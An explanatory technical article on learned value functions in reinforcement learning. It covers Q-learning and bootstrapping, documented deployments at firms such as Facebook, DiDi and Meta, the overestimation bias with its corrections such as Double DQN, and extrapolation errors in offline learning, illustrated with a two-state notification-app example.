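# Learned value functions in deployed reinforcement learning systems: overconfident predictions, misaligned rewards and oversight

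## What a value function is and where it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback, called reward, on earlier ones. Many such programs contain a value function, a learned prediction of the total reward, immediate and later, that a decision will bring. Companies have used learned value functions to send phone notifications, match drivers to passengers, bid for advertising and price hotel rooms. A wrong prediction in such a system can lead to a wrong action. Even accurate predictions can cause trouble, because the reward that engineers specified may differ from what people wanted.

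### A notification app with two states

An imaginary app decides each evening whether to send its user a notification. The program that decides is the *agent*. The situation it faces is the *state*, and here the user is either rested or saturated with messages. The agent has two *actions*, send and wait. Each evening it receives a *reward*, a single number, which here is the minutes the user then spends in the app. Sending to a rested user earns 18 minutes and leaves the user saturated. Sending to a saturated user earns 5 and leaves the user saturated. Waiting earns 0, and the user is rested by the next evening.

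A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always send" is a policy, and so is "send when rested, wait when saturated". We compare policies by their *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how fast the weight on later rewards shrinks. With γ = 0.8, a minute tomorrow counts as 0.8 of a minute today, and a minute the day after as 0.64. Starting from a rested user, always sending has a return of 38. The second policy, which alternates between sending and waiting, has a return of 50, even though it gives up 5 guaranteed minutes every second evening.

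The *Q-value* of an action is the predicted return of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the alternating policy the true figures are these:

| State | Send | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 50 | 40 |
| Saturated | 37 | 40 |

An agent that picks the larger value in each row reproduces the alternating policy without planning when it chooses, because the values already account for future rewards. When the user is saturated, sending has the higher immediate reward (5 against 0), but waiting has the higher value (40 against 37). In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) begins a list of practical pitfalls with confusing reward and value.

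### Learning the numbers

The four entries depend on one another. The 37 is 5 minutes now plus 0.8 times the 40 that a saturated user is worth tomorrow. The Bellman equation states this dependence in general:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy π chooses in s′. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over random outcomes. For the best possible policy, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′.

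If the agent had a full description of its environment, it could solve these equations directly. It usually has only experience, one step at a time. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, nudges the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The step size α sets how far an entry moves towards its target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Suppose all four entries start at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first evening the app sends to a rested user and earns 18. The target is 18 + 0.8 × 0 = 18, so the entry moves from 0 to 9. On the second evening the app waits and earns nothing. The target is now 0 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the entry for waiting moves from 0 to 3.6. Further updates will bring it closer to its true value of 40.

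That 7.2 is a discounted copy of the previous evening's estimate and contains no observed minutes. This is called *bootstrapping*, which means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate.

The alternative is to wait and add up the rewards actually received. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, compares the two approaches for the state value V(s), the expected return from a state when the policy chooses the actions. The observed-return target, also called the Monte Carlo target, requires the whole episode, while the bootstrapped target is available after every step. In the app, ten evenings of alternation from a rested start give an observed return of 44.6, and the remaining 5.4 would come from evenings after the record ends.

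An observed return doesn't depend on other value estimates, so their errors cannot affect it. But it takes a long time to collect, varies by chance, and reflects the policy that generated the data, which may not be the one to be deployed. A bootstrapped target can be computed from single steps in old logs and can estimate the value of a better policy than the one that produced them. However, each value learned this way inherits the errors of the estimates used to compute it.

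Deployed systems learn values both by averaging observed returns and by bootstrapping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Chinese budget hotel chain whose system averages observed returns without bootstrapping. The system is also a rare case where a table was enough. Ten booking periods, eleven revenue levels and three discount levels make 330 entries, which managers could read for themselves.

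Most problems have far too many states for a table. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to notify the administrators of a page, with hundreds of features in its state. Even a hundred yes-or-no features allow about 10³⁰ states, and any log will contain only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network replaces the table with a function that takes the features as input and outputs a Q-value for each action, and what the network learns from one user carries over to similar users. When there are millions of possible actions, the platform also uses the action's features as input and outputs one Q-value per state-action pair.

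Because the network generalises across states, correcting the value of one state shifts the values of others, including those used in the training targets. The network also returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in the data. Bista warns against assuming that the convergence of tabular methods carries over to neural networks.

### Three jobs for a value function

A learned value function can pick actions at run time, guide a search, or shape a policy during training and then be discarded. How much an operator can check depends a good deal on which of these roles it has.

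Facebook's push notification system is the clearest example of a value function determining the action. For each candidate notification, the network outputs Q(send) and Q(drop). The system maps the difference between them to a value from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, and sends the notification if that value reaches a threshold. An operator can inspect both Q-values for any decision. The platform also logs the possible actions, their probabilities, the action taken and the reward, which may arrive hours or days later.

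During training, the temporal-difference loss measures how far the network's Q-values are from their own bootstrapped targets, and the Monte Carlo loss compares them with logged returns. Gauci and colleagues note that the targets move with the network, so the temporal-difference loss mostly shows whether training is stable, and that the logged returns come from a policy that is often not the best one. Engineers at Facebook therefore watched both losses mainly for extreme values or runaway growth. Rawat's survey includes a small machine-replacement problem in which the *value error*, the difference between a learned Q-value and the true expected return, is large even though the error against the Bellman equation is zero.

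In the notification system, a feedback controller tunes the threshold to keep the mix of sent and dropped notifications close to that of the earlier system. If the network's preference for sending gradually rose for all users, the threshold would rise with it and the send rate would look normal. Someone would have to track the Q-values and the threshold directly to notice the change.

The ride-hailing company DiDi uses a value function, V, to guide a search. V estimates a driver's expected discounted income for the rest of the day from a given location. Every two seconds, a standard matching algorithm assigns waiting drivers to open requests using a score for each possible pairing. The score combines the fare, a penalty for things like pickup distance, and one learned term, the change in V between the driver's current location and the trip's destination. Go programs similarly use learned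 values to score positions during look-ahead, and the cooling controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses them to score candidate equipment settings.

This arrangement lets an operator inspect the candidates, their scores and the separate parts of each score. DiDi's deployed version stores V in a table by location, which replaced an earlier neural network, so in principle one could print it as a map and ask an experienced dispatcher whether it looks right. One could also rerun a match with the value term set to zero and see which assignments change. These checks depend on logging the parts of each score separately, because one can't tell from the final assignment alone whether V or the pickup penalty decided it.

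Meta discards the value function of its advertising bidder before launch. The company already had a bidding formula with a couple of dozen adjustable parameters. Its engineers trained a value network, usually called a *critic* in this role, on about 1.2 billion logged one-minute steps from some 200,000 campaigns. They used its predictions to adjust the parameters, and put only the parameters into production. MuZero-RC, DeepMind's controller for video compression, is similar in outline. It searches ahead using learned values during training, but when it runs, a policy network chooses the compression setting directly.

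When a system runs without its critic, the operator can still read the policy's parameters, or at least test its behaviour, and a formula with two dozen parameters is far easier to read than a neural network. But the system produces no predicted value at run time that the operator could compare with what happens next. If the critic overrated some kind of bid during training, the policy's parameters still reflect that mistake. The critic is best checked before launch, as Meta's engineers did by comparing its predictions with the returns that followed in a campaign simulator. Repeating the check later requires a saved copy of the critic.

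### Which deployments are on record

Rawat's survey collects the public evidence and is strict about what counts. The cooling trial aside, these are the main documented systems that use a learned value:

| System | Job of the learned value | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Picks send or drop | More activity and "meaningful interactions"; no figure given |
| Alibaba search advertising | Picks an hourly bidding level | 13.0% more purchases per unit of cost, across 1,000 advertisers |
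| Tmall markdown pricing | Picks a price band | Revenue per visitor of 0.22 against 0.16 under manual pricing (rescaled units) |
| Budget hotels in Shanghai | Picks a target discount | 11.8% more revenue per available room, in five hotels |
| DiDi dispatch | Scores matches in a search | 1.3% more driver income, in five cities |
| Meta bidding | Trains the policy, then discarded | 0.17% and 0.16% gains in two tests |
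| YouTube video compression | Trains the policy; not used to choose settings live | 4% lower bitrate on part of live traffic |
| Alibaba inventory | Trains the ordering policy | Stock turns over 1 to 2 days faster, against a simulation of the old policy |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because their baselines differ, ranging from manual pricing to a finely tuned controller. The hotel figure comes from a comparison with a weighted blend of other hotels, because charging guests different prices at the same moment was not allowed. Every figure in the right-hand column is a business result, not a measure of value error. A system can beat its predecessor even if its Q-values are badly wrong, as long as they rank the actions roughly correctly.

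Reinforcement learning does not require a value function. YouTube's video recommender, for example, learns its policy directly from logged returns. Its designers avoided Q-learning partly because value-based methods can be unstable with neural networks.

There is too little published evidence to say much about deployment in several fields. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling without a public primary source showing that reinforcement learning, and not just a predictive model, controlled it. Healthcare does not appear among the confirmed deployments. One advertising paper claims industrial use but reports only results on datasets. The finance evidence consists of tests on historical data, but trading firms have little reason to publish, so the lack of reported deployments is only weak evidence that there are none. Published accounts of deployments in any field show that the systems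 ran at the time, but mostly don't show whether they still do.

### An accounting of error

When a prediction and a real outcome disagree, the gap has three possible sources, and they call for different repairs. A simple identity keeps them apart:

$$\underbrace{\text{predicted} - \text{outcome}}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{(\text{predicted} - \text{training value})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(\text{training value} - \text{live value})}_{\text{environment change}} + \underbrace{(\text{live value} - \text{outcome})}_{\text{reward gap}}$$

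The training value is the true expected return in the environment that produced the training data. The live value is the true expected return, under the same reward, in the environment where the system now runs. The outcome is what people actually got, in the same units. All three are averages, since the result of any single evening can vary widely. Estimation error is value error measured in the training environment.

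Suppose a more developed version of the notification app predicts a return of 100 minutes. Its data come from winter, and the true expected return under winter conditions is 85. The app goes live in summer, when people are outdoors more, and the same policy earns 70. The company then asks users how many of those minutes they were glad to have spent, and they report 40. The total gap of 60 between the prediction and the minutes users valued consists of 15 from estimation error, 15 from environment change and 30 from the reward gap.

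This arithmetic always holds because the middle quantities cancel, and it shows what each repair can fix. More winter data or better training could remove the estimation error and bring the prediction down to 85. Retraining on summer data could bring it down to 70. Facebook retrained its notification network daily, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in deployment, treats changes in the live environment as a central difficulty because they can force a redesign of the learning algorithm. Neither repair would remove the remaining difference of 30, because even a perfectly trained and up-to-date network would correctly predict 70 while users got 40.

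The terms can also have opposite signs. If the training value is 85 and the live value is 70, a prediction of 70 underestimates the training value by 15, which offsets the drop of 15 caused by the change in environment. Comparing predictions with live returns would show no error, but the match will last only until conditions change again.

Some of the four quantities are harder to get than others. An operator can read the prediction off the network and average live returns once the rewards arrive. Estimating the training value requires a simulator or a large log gathered under the same policy. Without that estimate, the operator knows only that prediction and live value differ by 30, not how much of the difference comes from bad estimation and how much from a changed world. The outcome is usually the hardest to get, because the operator must measure something the reward left out and judge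 how to convert it into the same units.

However, the size of a gap doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does. Adding 100 to every entry in the two-state table doesn't change the app's behavior. But if only the entry for sending to a saturated user rises, from 37 to 41, the app starts sending every evening, and the return from a saturated user falls from 40 to 25.

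## Why choosing the highest estimate favours errors

In the notification app, a single Q-value that is 4 minutes too high makes the agent send every evening. If the same Q-value were 4 minutes too low, the agent's behaviour would not change, because it already would not send to a saturated user. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate is more likely to act on an estimate that is too high than on one that is too low. The estimates it acts on are therefore too high on average, even when the errors across all the actions average zero. This upward bias is called *overestimation*.

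### The optimiser's curse

The effect also arises outside reinforcement learning, wherever someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for decision analysis, in which a company values possible projects before committing to one. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a company that picks the top project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For a thousand options, the figure would be about 3.2.

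The company chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, and the chosen option is worth no more than the best one. The chosen option's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value. This holds even if the errors are not normal or independent.

Independence affects the size of the bias, though. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company picks it. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is equally often too high or too low, and the bias disappears. For example, a wrong guess about the amount of oil in a field raises or lowers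 the estimated value of every plan for developing that field, so it doesn't favour any one plan.

Real differences between the options also reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler spaced three options evenly, with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. A fault in their simulation made the original disappointment figures too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, gave these instead:

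| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the company picks the right project almost three times out of four and still expects a disappointment of more than half a standard deviation. (The original figure was 0.22.)

### Two bounds on the bias

Q-learning builds this selection into its own training. The maximum in its target runs over estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the consequence at a time when researchers were combining Q-learning with neural networks and often failing. They assumed that the estimates in the next state have independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all m actions there are equally good, the target is too high on average by

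$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The γ comes from discounting, and the fraction comes from the average position of the highest of m random points on a line from −ε to ε. The points cut the line into m + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 2ε/(m + 1). The highest point is one piece below the top, so its average position is ε − 2ε/(m + 1), which equals ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

If ten actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 9/11, or about 0.82, on average. It will be too low only if all ten errors are negative, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

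The formula gives the maximum bias under these assumptions, because the highest estimate cannot exceed the highest true value plus the highest error. When one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, the errors cannot change which action has the highest estimate, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to come close to the maximum in robot navigation, where many small movements lead to places of nearly equal merit. They expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good.

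A lower bound came much later. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, dropped the assumption that the errors are random. Suppose again that m actions are equally good, that their errors sum to exactly zero, and that the average squared error is C, which is above zero. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

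Let M be the largest error. Since no error exceeds M and the errors sum to zero, their average squared error is largest when m − 1 of them equal M and the other equals −(m − 1)M. That average is (m − 1)M², so (m − 1)M² must be at least C, and M must be at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, this bound is 1/3, which is reached when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low.

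This bound falls as the number of actions grows, while Smith and Winkler's figures rise, because the bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, which is a very specific one. With ordinary random errors, bias increases with the number of actions.

The lower bound holds whatever caused the errors, which matters more in practice. van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with a noise-free example. They gave ten actions identical true values, which varied smoothly with the state, and fitted a separate polynomial to each action using exact values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The fitted curves disagreed in the gaps, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample exactly but was less accurate between them, and the overestimation got worse, so a bigger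 network is not a reliable fix.

### How bootstrapping spreads the bias

The inflated target becomes the Q-value of one action, which then enters the target for the action before it. Consider a long chain of decisions in which every state offers ten equally good actions, and in which the network's estimates scatter independently around their targets by up to 1 in either direction. The discount factor is 0.99. The estimates for the last decision are right on average. One decision earlier, the targets are 0.99 × 0.82, or 0.81, too high. Two decisions earlier they inherit that 0.81 and pick up another 0.82 from the new maximum, and after discounting the total is 1.61. If c stands for the 0.82 that each maximum adds, the bias far from the end of the chain is

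$$\gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 c + \dots = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.81}{0.01} = 81$$

The total error builds up slowly, reaching about 8 after ten decisions and 51 after a hundred. With the notification app's discount factor of 0.8, the same errors would add up to only 3.3.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100 at this discount factor. Errors of at most 1 per estimate, or 1% of that range, have produced a bias of 81.

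The chain is an idealisation, because few tasks offer ten equally good actions at every step and a network's errors at neighbouring states tend to be related. Still, researchers have measured biases of this kind. In a preliminary study, *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) trained a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a cart. The task gives 1 point per step for at most 200 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the best possible return from the start is about 181. The network's estimate was too high by 1,459 on average, although even an endless game would be worth only 1,000. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.97, the excess fell to 3.5 and the agent balanced the pole just as well. Lowering the discount factor isn't always an option, because it makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, and Wagenbach and Sabatelli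 warn that the agent may then miss the best policy.

Thrun and Schwartz showed how the accumulated bias can make learning fail altogether. In their setting, the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal. Values should fall with distance from the goal, because each extra step discounts the reward again, and the agent finds its way by moving towards higher values. Overestimation adds c at each step away from the goal. If it adds more than discounting removes, places further away look better than places nearby. This happens when the discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 with five actions and errors within ±0.1. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) still takes this condition as the starting point for the subject.

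A single overestimate at the start of a path can make the agent rank its actions wrongly, even if it has learned every later value correctly. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions, the errors must stay below 0.0094, less than one hundredth of the goal reward. They also trained a simulated robot to steer round an obstacle, using six kinds of function approximator. The best failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker approximators, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

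One remedy they suggested was to put more observed rewards into the target and rely less on estimates. A system that averages whole observed returns, like the Shanghai hotel system, avoids the accumulation of errors entirely. The optimiser's curse can still apply once, when the system picks the discount level with the highest estimate.

### When an error changes the action

The bias of 81 is harmless if it is the same for every action, just like adding 100 to every entry in the app's table. Errors cause trouble when they differ between actions.

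Bootstrapping can turn an even error into an uneven one. Suppose one action leads to a state with ten equally good options, each worth 10, and another leads to a state with a single option worth 10.5. Errors are again spread within ±1. The maximum over the ten options averages 10.82, while the estimate for the single option averages 10.5. If the immediate rewards are equal, the agent will tend to prefer the worse route because it leads to a state with more equally good options. The inflation may be harmless within each state, but it distorts the comparison between them. Van Hasselt and colleagues give this as the reason that combining overestimation with bootstrapping is damaging.

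How large an error must be to change a decision depends on the *action gap*, the difference between the true Q-values of the best and second-best actions. In the notification app, the gap is 10 minutes for a rested user (50 against 40) and 3 minutes for a saturated one (40 against 37). The best action still has the highest estimate if every estimate is wrong by less than half the gap. The decision is therefore safe if each estimate is wrong by less than 5 minutes for a rested user, but less than 1.5 minutes for a saturated one.

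When errors are larger than that, there is still a limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest error in any estimate, for any state and action, measured against the true values under the best policy. Write Q* for those true values, Q̂ for the estimates, a* for the best action, and â for the action with the highest estimate. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,\hat a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,a^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a^*)-2\varepsilon$$

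The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest estimate. Each decision therefore costs at most 2ε. The agent may pay that cost again at every later decision, and the discounted total is

$$2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The loss in the app example can equal this bound. Suppose the estimate for waiting with a saturated user is 1.5 too low and the estimate for sending is 1.5 too high, so that both are 38.5, and the agent breaks the tie by sending. It then sends every evening, which reduces the return from a saturated user by 15 minutes. The bound is also 2 × 1.5/0.2 = 15 minutes.

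Thrun and Schwartz credit Singh and Yee with worst-case bounds of this type. The bound is often too loose to be very useful. If every estimate is 81 too high and γ is 0.99, it allows a loss of up to 16,200, although the actual loss is zero. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the largest error in any situation, including those that rarely came up in training, and this can't be determined from a low average error on the training data.

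The size of the gap matters most when an agent's estimates are more accurate for some actions than others. Suppose one familiar action has an exact estimate and is truly 1 point better than each of five unfamiliar actions, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. An unfamiliar action has a higher estimate than the familiar one if its error exceeds 1, which happens 37% of the time. The chance that none of the five errors exceeds 1 is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so the agent picks an unfamiliar action and loses a point about 90% of the time. It would make this mistake 37% of the time with one unfamiliar action and 99% of the time with ten.

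In this example, the action that looks best of the five has an estimate about 3.5 points above its true value on average, so it appears about 2.5 points better than the familiar action when it is really 1 point worse. More data on the familiar action would not help, because its estimate is already exact.

Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates according to how noisy they are. In the example, suppose earlier experience indicates that the true values of unfamiliar actions are scattered around a known mean with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 3, so their variance is nine times as large, and the correction under Bayes' rule keeps only a tenth of the distance between each estimate and that mean. If the mean is 1 point below the familiar action, an unfamiliar action needs an estimate 10 points above the mean to be chosen. With the true values given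 above, the chance that any of the five reaches that threshold is about 0.2%. Ben-Haim raises the problem of where the probabilities would come from. The calculation needs a prior for the true values and a figure for the noise, and Q-learning supplies neither.

### Selecting with one estimate and scoring with another

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 to reduce the bias without a prior. Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate in the next state and uses that same estimate as the action's value, so an overestimate that gets an action picked also goes into the target.

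Double Q-learning keeps two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and assigns each new experience at random to one of them. When it updates Q₁, the target is

$$r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

Here arg max means the action with the highest value, not the value itself. Q₁ selects the action and Q₂ scores it. When the algorithm updates Q₂, the two swap roles. In the example with ten equally good actions, Q₁'s estimate for the selected action is still 0.82 too high on average. But Q₂ learned from different experiences, and if its errors are independent of Q₁'s, its score for that action is right on average.

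When the actions are not equally good, double estimation can produce estimates that are too low. Suppose the familiar action has a true value of 1 and its five unfamiliar rivals each have a true value of 0. The ordinary maximum averages about 3.6. With double estimation, Q₁ selects an unfamiliar action 90% of the time, and Q₂ scores it at 0 on average, so the result averages 0.1. This is a fair estimate for the action Q₁ would take, but it is below the best available value, which is 1.

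### The Atari comparison

In 2015 a team at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Van Hasselt and colleagues used it to test whether overestimation does harm in practice. The games were a favourable setting for DQN because the network was flexible and the games were deterministic.

DQN already kept a delayed copy of its network, called the target network, and refreshed it every 10,000 steps to keep the training targets stable. In the new version, Double DQN, the current network selected the next action and the delayed copy scored it. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the settings that the original team had tuned for DQN, which if anything put Double DQN at a disadvantage. Each network trained on one game for 200 million frames, which took about a week on a single graphics processor.

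"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured the bias by comparing the average Q-value with the discounted return that the trained policy earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates grew so large that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns, and its learning was steadier in both games. Because the two algorithms differ only in how they compute the target, this is good evidence that overestimation caused the drop in scores.

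In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's performance. In one test, games began normally and lasted up to five minutes. In a harder test, the agents started from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play and had up to 30 minutes. The researchers also ran the harder test with a tuned version of Double DQN, whose changes included updating the target network less often.

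| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Normal starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

With normal starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Switching to Double DQN raised the score in *Road Runner* from 233% to 617% but lowered it in *Centipede* from 63% to 21%. In *Pong*, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate. The bias was present in every game but did serious harm in some and none in others, as expected if the damage depends on how uneven the errors are and how wide the action gaps are.

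These agents are a decade old, so their scores don't measure what game-playing programs can do now. The experiment is still useful because it changed one line of an algorithm and measured both the agents' predictions and how well they played.

### After Double DQN

Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from scoring it, because its second network is an old copy of the first and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions, each with its own loss and random batches of experience, and used each to score the actions selected by the other. The two functions shared every layer except the last. During play, the agent chose actions using the average of their estimates.

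Nagarajan and colleagues tested Deep Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Deep Double Q-learning reduced the overestimation in 42 games and played better in 47. Its aggregate score (the average over the middle half of all runs) was 31% higher. It also updates its network half as often, which might by itself have slowed the build-up of errors. When the researchers doubled the update rate on 11 games to check this, overestimation stayed below Double DQN's, although the agent played worse than at the lower rate.

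The other variants show that less bias does not guarantee better play. When the two value functions had separate networks, overestimation fell so far that many estimates were too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made play much worse. The more independent the two functions are, the less each can benefit from what the other has learned. Shared layers help with learning but also introduce the same errors into both functions.

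Another family of methods trains several critics and lowers the target when they disagree. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, use the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\big[\,Q_{\min}-\alpha\,\sigma_Q\,\big]$$

Here Q_min is the lowest of the critics' values for the next action, σ_Q is their standard deviation, and α, which is not the step size here, sets the strength of the penalty. If two critics give 50 and 44, the minimum is 44 and the standard deviation is 3, so with α = 0.2 the bracket comes to 43.4. If both give 47, it stays at 47. Taking the minimum was already common practice, and with only two critics the new term just increases the penalty that taking the minimum already applies. This is because the minimum is the critics' average minus half the difference between them, and the standard deviation is proportional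 to the same difference.

Soffair and Katz added the penalty to TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms for controlling simulated robots, and tested them on six movement tasks. With α = 0.2, the penalty raised returns by an average of 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC, but the results varied widely. On a task with a four-legged robot, TD3's return rose from 3,800 to 6,400, while SAC's fell from 6,300 to 4,500. Each result averages the best scores from only five runs, and picking the best score from each run also favours lucky results.

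In training from fixed datasets, the largest average gain was 11.8%, on data from untrained agents, where the strongest penalty worked best. Disagreement between the critics fell and returns mostly rose, but Soffair and Katz did not compare the critics' predictions with the returns that followed, so the experiments don't show how far value error fell. The penalty cannot detect a mistake that the critics share, because their predictions still agree.

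*Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) removes the maximum from the update. Its method learns a state value V alongside the Q-values and trains both towards r + γV(s′). Because the update never selects the highest estimate, it does not favour estimates that are too high by chance. However, V reflects the actions the agent took, including exploratory ones, so it approaches the value of the best policy only as the agent's behaviour approaches that policy. In ten Atari games, the method matched or beat seven alternatives, including Double DQN.

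### Optimism, exploration and the cost of correction

Some optimism is useful because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions it has little data on. A well-known way to encourage this is to add a bonus to uncertain values. If overestimation has the same effect, removing it could make the agent explore too little.

van Hasselt and colleagues reply that the two are different things. An exploration bonus goes to actions the agent has seldom tried, and it shrinks as experience accumulates. Overestimation enters through the updates themselves, and it is largest where many options look alike, which need not be where the agent has most to learn. They call it overoptimism "in the face of apparent certainty". Thrun and Schwartz had already noted that it can keep an agent from learning the best policy.

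The reply correctly explains where the bias comes from, but it doesn't show whether correcting the bias always helps. An agent that is still learning will try an action it overrates, receive a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. If it underrates a good action, it may never try that action and so never get the data to correct the mistake. Underestimation can therefore last longer than overestimation of the same size.

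Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that Double Q-learning's correction for overestimation led to worse play in blackjack, where the best strategy loses 0.045 per hand on average. Double Q-learning underestimated the starting values by 0.08, while ordinary Q-learning overestimated them by only 0.008. The double agent played defensively and tended to stand when it should have drawn another card. Versions of Q-learning that slightly overestimated earned more. In a small grid task with random rewards, where the true starting value was 0.36, ordinary Q-learning overestimated it by 14.4 and Double Q-learning underestimated it by 7.2.

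Whether optimistic value estimates are tolerable depends mostly on whether the agent can correct them from experience, and on how much harm its mistakes do in the process. In a video game, the agent loses a few lives. A deployed system with frozen values will keep repeating an overrated action, however poor the results, unless someone retrains it. An agent training on a fixed log never receives a low reward for an action that the log doesn't contain, so it can't correct that estimate from experience.

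## Values for actions the data never showed

Many organisations cannot let an untrained program experiment on customers, patients or machines, but they have years of records of what their staff or older software did. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed set of such records, without trying new actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, name robotics, logistics and operations research as fields where data exist but trials are costly or dangerous. *HOFLON* (2025) applies the approach to industrial plants during start-up and changes of product grade. Hospitals, similarly, cannot vary drug doses at random to see what happens, but they know which doses doctors chose and how the patients fared.

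A record of past decisions shows only the result of the action someone took. If a doctor gave a low dose, nobody knows what a high dose would have done, so training on the record can't correct a network that overrates the high dose. Facebook's daily retraining eases this problem, because each new log includes results of the network's own recent choices.

### One update that goes wrong

Suppose the notification app's log comes from the alternating policy, which sends to rested users and waits with saturated ones. A network trained on this log has the correct values for both actions, 50 for sending to a rested user and 40 for waiting with a saturated one. It also outputs a value for sending to a saturated user, which never happens in the log. The true value is 37. But every message in the training data earned 18 minutes, and the network outputs 44, which is 6 less than its value for sending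 to a rested user.

Training now reaches a record of a rested user who received a message, spent 18 minutes in the app and became saturated. The target is

$$18 + 0.8 \times \max(40,\,44) = 53.2$$

The correct target is 50. The maximum selected the unrecorded action, so the error in that action's value has spread to an action that the log covers well. The update for the evening before, when the app waited, then uses the 53.2, which gives a target of 0.8 × 53.2, or 42.6, instead of 40.

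The same network estimates the value of sending to a rested user and to a saturated user, so raising one estimate tends to raise the other. If the difference between them stays at 6, the estimate for a saturated user rises to 47.2, which raises the next target for a rested user to 55.8. These increases continue until the values settle at 66 for sending to a rested user, 60 for sending to a saturated user and 52.8 for waiting. Every estimate for a recorded action then equals its target (18 + 0.8 × 60 = 66, and 0.8 × 66 = 52.8), so the training loss is zero. The agent sends every evening, and when it starts with a saturated user it predicts a return of 60 but gets 25.

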